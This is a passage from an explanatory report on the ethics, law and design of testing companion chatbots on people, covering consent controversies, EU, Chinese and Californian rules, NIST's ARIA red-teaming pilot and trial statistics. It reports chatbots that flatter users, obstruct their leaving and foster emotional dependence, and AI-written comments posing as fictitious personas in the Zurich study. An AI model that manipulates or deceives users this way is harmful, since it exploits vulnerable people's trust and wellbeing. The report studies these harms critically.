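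The researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as consent. Cornell University, where one of them worked, concluded that its ethics board did not need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment itself. The journal later published an expression of concern about whether users had given informed consent and been able to opt out. The tiny average effect doesn't show that every user was unharmed, because nobody had screened out people with depression or checked on them afterwards.

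In January 2023, Robert Morris, a co-founder of the peer-support service Koko, announced that the service had used the language model GPT-3 to help write supportive messages to about 4,000 people. Human helpers could edit the drafts or send them unchanged. Morris said that people rated these messages more highly than those written by humans alone, but that the messages stopped working once people learned that a machine had helped write them. Many readers concluded that Koko had experimented on distressed people without telling them. Morris replied that they had misunderstood him and that users had known about the feature.

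The dispute shows why researchers should record exactly what each person was told, and when. People seeking comfort may care a lot whether another human wrote the words, even if the words are good. An ethics board would probably have raised this concern beforehand, but Koko had not asked one to review the work.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Some comments were written as if by a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some, a model first estimated the other user's age, sex and politics from their earlier posts. The researchers had consulted the university's ethics committee, which advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The forum's moderators,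 who had banned undisclosed AI comments, made the experiment public in April 2025. After the outcry, the researchers decided not to publish.

People can respond differently when they know they are talking to a machine, which is a real problem for research on persuasion. The team might have defended the secrecy on these grounds, but they could have recruited volunteers who agreed in advance to some deception and learned the details afterwards. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) shows a more respectful way to study an online community. The researchers announced their presence to the moderators of a forum about AI companions before collecting any data, and invited them to review the survey and interview questions. They later asked interviewees to comment on a draft.

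### Whether an untested release is also an experiment

Defenders of product testing reply that releasing an untested chatbot to everyone also exposes people to unknown risks without their consent, and that the company learns less because it has no control group. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer, who defended aspects of Facebook's study, calls the tendency to overlook this the "A/B illusion". People may object to comparing two versions even though they would have accepted either if the company had simply imposed it.

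The Belmont Report partly supports this reply. It defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, so a new procedure is not research merely because nobody has tried it. But it also says, with medicine in mind, that radically new procedures should be formally researched early on to establish whether they are safe and effective. The same reasoning applied to chatbots implies that an untested release is worse than a careful trial, even though only the trial would need an ethics board's approval.

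Testing an update on a small share of users first can limit how many people it harms. Suppose an update would harm 0.1% of a chatbot's 800 million weekly users. Releasing it to everyone would harm 800,000 people, while testing it first on 1% of users would harm 8,000. But the company prevents the other 792,000 cases only if the test measures the harm and the company acts on the result. OpenAI's test of its flattering GPT-4o update did not measure the harm.

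The reply also doesn't remove the need to ask people for consent. If releasing a product without consent is wrong, that doesn't make testing it without consent right. The reply doesn't excuse the Zurich experiment either, because the forum's users would not otherwise have encountered those fictitious personas as part of an ordinary product. It works best when a company would otherwise release one of two versions to everyone, has no reason to think either is more dangerous, and will measure wellbeing as well as use.

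Companies could match their consent requests to the risk of each change, since asking about every change in wording would be impractical and users would soon stop reading the requests. For minor changes, they could explain plainly that they run tests and let users opt out. For changes that might increase attachment, such as a warmer manner or messages that invite people back, they could test only on adults who had explicitly agreed, limit their exposure and have someone watch for harm. These volunteers would probably be keener on chatbots than most users, so a company should still release the update gradually, keep measuring its effects and tell people afterwards which version they had used.

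## Laws and proposed standards for testing

A company can usually decide whether to test a companion chatbot on people before releasing it. Lawmakers have mostly banned certain effects on users or required safeguards, risk assessments and reports. None of the laws and programmes in this table requires a company to run a randomised trial.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Evidence from people | Vulnerable groups | State in October 2026 |
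| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Companies that supply or use AI systems in the EU | No set test, but a breach depends on effects on people | Age, disability, social or economic situation | In force since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Developers who try out listed high-risk systems on people | Conditions for such tests, but no duty to run them | Protection for age and disability | Start date of August 2026 |
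| China's Interim Measures | Providers of emotional chatbots to the public in China | Usage figures and complaints | Minors and older people | In force since July 2026 |
| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | Counts of crisis referrals | Known minors | In force since January 2026 |
| California SB 1119 | Operators of companion chatbots | Risk assessments and audits | Children | Signed in September 2026 |
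| FTC orders | Seven companies | Answers about the tests they already run | Children and teenagers | Issued in September 2025 |
| NIST's ARIA programme | Nobody; companies volunteer | Short sessions with human testers | No special provision | Pilot report published |

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems from using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made. It also prohibits them from distorting people's behaviour by exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the practice causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A company can break them without intending harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is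 higher.

The farewell experiments alone would not prove a breach, because keeping people talking for another minute or so changes their behaviour but is not a significant harm. A regulator would need evidence of what such tactics do to users over weeks or months, and the Act prescribes no method for obtaining it. The Act's list of vulnerabilities also omits loneliness, so lonely people might qualify only on other grounds, such as age.

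The French university law clinic DIGILAW Clinique, at SciencesPo, and the European consumer organisation BEUC argue that Article 5 of the EU AI Act is hard to apply to AI companions because its terms are uncertain and its requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm. They want the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation explicitly, without requiring physical harm. The Act's preamble does mention harm to psychological health, so proving that a chatbot caused the harm may be a bigger obstacle than the wording.

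They also tested Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI by posing as vulnerable users. They judged that Character.AI allowed deception and sexualised content, and that Replika had strong guardrails but a design that fostered dependency. They did not measure dependency in Replika's users.

Articles 60 and 61 of the Act govern testing in real-world conditions. A developer must submit a plan to the national authority, get its approval and register the test, which can last six months and may be extended by six more. Participants must give informed consent, and they can leave without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted. The developer must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. That last condition suits software that screens job applicants, because an employer can ignore its recommendation,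 but nobody can reverse a participant's attachment to a system in the same way.

Most companion chatbots fall outside these two articles, which cover the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III. The list includes uses in recruitment, education, credit and policing, but not companionship. A companion that infers emotions from a user's voice might count as an emotion recognition system, but one that infers them from text would not, because the Act's definition requires biometric data. A company can therefore test an ordinary text companion on volunteers without submitting an Article 60 plan, although data protection law and any national rules on research still apply.

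### China's rules on emotional dependence

China has the most specific rules on dependence. Its Interim Measures for human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Science and Technology Daily's *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* (2026). They cover services that imitate a person's character and provide continuing emotional interaction to the public in China. Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't involve such interaction. It may be hard to decide whether the rules cover a general-purpose chatbot that some people use for work and others for company.

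The Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated the full text of China's interim measures on human-like interactive AI services in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). Article 8 forbids providers from pandering to users so much that they induce emotional dependence or addiction and damage users' real relationships. Article 10 forbids them from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact or induce dependence. Under Article 19, a provider must stop the service promptly when a user asks to leave and may not keep the conversation going to obstruct the exit. This appears to rule out most of the farewell tactics found in companion apps. An inspector could check compliance with Article 19 from transcripts, but transcripts alone would not prove that a chatbot had induced dependence.

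Providers may not offer virtual relatives or partners to minors, and need a parent's consent to offer other emotional services to children under 14. They must create a special mode for minors and give older users guidance and prominent warnings. According to City-Yuwa's translation, all users should get a reminder after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) instead describes the reminder as a duty towards users who show signs of dependence.

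A provider must assess its service's safety before launch, after a major change caused by new technology, and when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. It sends a report of the assessment to the provincial internet regulator. The report covers training data, responses to users in crisis, complaints, protections for minors and older people, and the number, ages and usage time of users. This is useful information about real use, but the list does not include a comparison group or any measure of loneliness or dependence.

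In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (2026), the Chinese legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin criticise the rules for using a single criterion to identify vulnerable groups. They would add mental state as a criterion and require a risk test before launch. Providers would then have to collect more sensitive information about adults to find out which of them are vulnerable.

The fines are small. Latham & Watkins put the maximum at about $15,000 for serious violations, or $30,000 if someone's life or health suffers. By comparison, the Stanford experiment in which people gave up AI for two weeks would have cost about $26,000 in participant payments alone if everyone had complied:

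(306 × $80) + (319 × $5.71) ≈ $26,300

The authorities can also order a provider to close the service, which a large company would probably fear more than the fine.

### California and the other states

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot is not human and prompt them to take a break. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. JCOTS notes that many advocacy groups withdrew their support after the legislature changed the bill at the industry's request, for example by exempting smart speakers and video games.

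California's SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, replaces SB 243's duties towards minors. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, with public support from OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). It cannot take effect before January 2027 unless the legislature passed it as an urgent measure. Operators must establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. If they admit children, they must assess the risks before offering a new or substantially modified chatbot and document how they will reduce them, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*. Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* describes the law as the first in the country to require independent child-safety audits and annual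 risk assessments. Neither summary lists a requirement to run studies with participants.

By default, SB 1119 limits children to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, and turns off notifications and long-term memory, with some exceptions for memory from age 16. The month-long trials can't show whether these defaults will help, because their participants were adults who averaged far less than an hour a day, and the British finding that memory made no difference came from 20 short conversations. Lawmakers may have good reasons to act before better evidence exists, but if they do, they should arrange to measure the results.

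A rule can also require more certainty than any test can provide. CBS News' *Newsom signs new laws to protect kids from social media* reports that in 2025 the governor vetoed a bill that would have banned chatbots for under-18s unless companies could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Suppose a company ran 10,000 representative conversations and found no failures. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. With a million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 300 failures daily. A law can instead set a maximum failure rate that companies can test for, but lawmakers may find it politically difficult to name an acceptable number.

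US states considered about 100 chatbot bills in 2026 and had enacted 16 by the end of July, according to JCOTS. Several follow SB 243 in requiring disclosures, crisis protocols and annual reports. Attorneys general usually enforce them, often with few staff and no technical agency to define vague phrases such as "reasonable efforts". For Virginia, JCOTS proposes that companies file an assessment of emotional and relational risks with the state's behavioural health department and report harmful incidents. JCOTS would review the quality of these reports after a year and recommend improvements.

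### Federal questions about companies' tests

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, sent orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC's aim, as quoted by JCOTS, was to learn "what steps, if any, companies have taken" to evaluate their chatbots as companions. The FTC asked how the companies test for harm before release and monitor for it afterwards, particularly among children and teenagers.

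The companies must answer the FTC's orders, but the orders don't require them to run new tests. A company that has never measured dependence can say so. The answers could still show whether companies already hold evidence that outside researchers lack. Publication may take years. The FTC ordered a similar study of social media and video services in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024.

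Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. One proposal, the SAFE BOTs Act, would have the health department study the effects of chatbots on minors' mental health for four years. It is the only federal bill on JCOTS's list that calls for long-term research on users. It would also bar states from passing laws on the same matters, so a state could not respond to early results with its own rule.

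### NIST's pilot with human testers

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried to combine several kinds of test in its programme Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes three levels. In model testing, NIST sends fixed prompts to an application. In red-teaming, people try to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people use it for an ordinary purpose and answer a questionnaire.

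Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications for the pilot. The applications had to plan meals, help with travel, or discuss television series without revealing the plot. These tasks stood in for other risks. For example, a tester getting an application to reveal a plot twist was similar to one extracting private information.

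NIST (2025) reports that seven annotators made 1,582 judgements about 508 conversations. Before a calibration step, they recorded 185 rule violations and 445 cases without one, so 29% of the clear verdicts were violations. After calibration, the counts were 49 and 218, or 18%. Some testers were trying to cause failures, so neither percentage estimates how often the applications fail in ordinary use.

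NIST combined the annotators' judgements and the testers' answers into risk scores from 0 to 10. It published these examples:

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red-teaming | Field testing | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| Television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| Meals | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

The rows can't be compared because each covers a different application doing a different task. Within each row, the overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores, so a good result at one level can't cancel a bad one at another. Ordinary users exposed the most risk in the television application, which had looked fairly safe when tested with fixed prompts. Fixed prompts exposed the most risk in the meal planner. Testing with people can therefore find problems that fixed prompts miss, but it doesn't make the prompts unnecessary.

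The ARIA pilot did not test for dependence. Its questionnaires covered whether people trusted the application, could rely on it and would use it again. Trust, reliance and repeat use are good signs in a meal planner but could be early signs of a problem in an AI companion. To study dependence, ARIA would need a companionship task, the same testers over several weeks, a control group, and measures of loneliness, sleep and loss of control.

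ARIA is voluntary and is not a certification programme, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. The pilot is still a useful precedent because a public agency tested companies' products with people and published the questionnaires for others to use.

### Professional advice and staged testing

The American Psychological Association (APA) issued a non-binding health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps in November 2025. It advises people not to rely on them as a substitute for psychotherapy, and calls for safeguards against unhealthy dependence, extra protection for vulnerable users and more rigorous research. In an APA survey that JCOTS cites, 35% of psychologists had patients who used a chatbot as an additional mental health professional.

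Some researchers propose testing AI in stages, as drug developers do. A new drug is tested for safety in a small group, then in larger groups, and reaches the market only after trials show that it works and its risks are acceptable. In *Safe before sale*, Stein and Dunlop (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, recommended similar checkpoints for powerful AI models. Developers would have to provide evidence of safety, and regulators could examine it directly.

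*Large language models could change the future of behavioral healthcare* (Stade, Stirman and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving psychotherapy software more independence gradually. The software would first assist a therapist, then suggest responses for the therapist to review, and only later treat patients alone. This approach is harder to apply to AI companions, because no professional supervises them at any stage.

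For companion chatbots, regulators could combine the methods already described into a sequence like this one:

| Stage | Participants | Requirement for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated conversations | None | The chatbot keeps its boundaries with lonely and distressed personas |
| Single sessions | A few hundred adults | It lets people leave and doesn't pressure them |
| Randomised trial | Thousands of adults for some weeks | Any rise in dependence is below an agreed limit |
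| Limited release | About 1% of users, with their consent | Signs of reliance and crisis do not increase |
| Full release | Everyone admitted to the service | Monitoring continues, with new trials after major changes |

The agreed limit in the third row matters a great deal. If a law asked only for a trial that finds no significant harm, a company could pass by running one too small to find anything. A stricter rule would require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie below a limit set in advance, an approach called a non-inferiority trial. If the limit is a rise in dependence of 0.1 standard deviations, and the new chatbot is really no worse than the old one, an 80% chance of passing requires:

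people in each group ≈ 15.7 ÷ 0.1² = 1,570

Suppose a trial of this size measures a rise of 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. The chatbot passes because the whole interval is below the limit. If a trial with 100 people in each group measures the same rise, the interval runs from −0.26 to 0.30. Neither trial shows a statistically significant harm, but only the larger one rules out a rise above the limit.

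A company could also pass every trial while its chatbot slowly made users more dependent. Each new version could raise dependence by 0.05 standard deviations over the last and stay under the limit. After ten versions, the total rise would be 0.5 standard deviations. To prevent this, regulators could require a comparison with a fixed older version, or with people who don't use a companion chatbot.

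### Cost and delay

The cost of a trial depends mainly on how rare the harm is. The British trial paid participants £12 an hour, so four hours each for its 2,028 people would have cost about £97,000 in basic pay. Detecting a rise in a serious harm from 0.15% to 0.30% would take about 31,400 people. At the same rate and hours, their basic pay would cost about £1.5 million, before bonuses, staff and clinical support. A company with hundreds of millions of users could easily afford this, but a small app maker could not.

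Regulators could require the larger trials only from companies with more than a certain number of users. China uses a threshold of this kind as one of the triggers for its safety assessments. Small companies could share the cost of testing a common feature, such as messages that invite people back. But a threshold would leave users of small apps with less protection, and some of these apps may attract particularly vulnerable people.

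Delay is a more serious objection because companies change their models often. If a trial takes six months and a company updates its chatbot monthly, the results apply to a version six updates old. Waiting can also harm people. A rule requiring a month-long trial before every change would have delayed OpenAI's October 2025 update to GPT-5, which greatly improved the model's results on the company's test of emotional reliance.

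A workable rule would therefore exempt urgent safety fixes and require new trials only after major changes. California's phrase "substantially modified" and China's rule on major changes suggest a similar threshold, but each needs a measurable definition. Regulators could have companies test every update with simulated conversations and run a human trial if the results change by more than a set amount. However, this would miss changes that the simulated test doesn't measure, as OpenAI's tests missed the flattery in its GPT-4o update.

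Trials can also study features that persist from one model to the next. If several experiments showed that people become more dependent on chatbots that reproach them for leaving, a regulator could restrict this behaviour in every product and check transcripts for compliance. The effect would need to be retested occasionally, because the behaviour may affect people differently once they are used to it or when chatbots are more capable.

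### Who runs the tests and sees the data

Companies that test their own products choose what to measure, whom to test and which results to publish. JCOTS finds that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing, and concludes from the history of social media that voluntary commitments have mostly failed to prevent harm. California has adopted two more laws in response: SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors with standards for their independence, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argues that the industry cannot just assess itself.

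An independent auditor can confirm that a company followed its procedures and reported its results honestly. But if the company never measured dependence, the auditor can't learn from its paperwork how many users are dependent, and would need access to usage records or the power to commission a study. Companies could also publish the outcomes they plan to measure and their planned analysis before a trial begins, so that outsiders can see whether they later left out an unwelcome result.

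Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access, since the records contain intimate conversations. But outside researchers don't always need to read them. They could send an approved classifier to run on the company's computers and receive only totals, much as OpenAI's researchers studied millions of conversations without reading them. To check the classifier's errors, an independent reviewer would still have to read a small sample of conversations, preferably from users who had consented.

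Monitoring after release can detect harms too rare for a trial, but the numbers are easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 users are in crisis each month. Software that recognises half of them makes 500 referrals to crisis services, and better software that recognises 90% makes 900. After a company switched to the better software, an annual report of the kind SB 243 requires would show a sharp rise in referrals even though no more people were in crisis. Regulators should require companies to estimate how many cases they miss and to record when they change the software. They could also have companies introduce a major update to randomly chosen groups of consenting adults at different times, using the same detection software for everyone. The groups still waiting would show how many crises to expect without the update.
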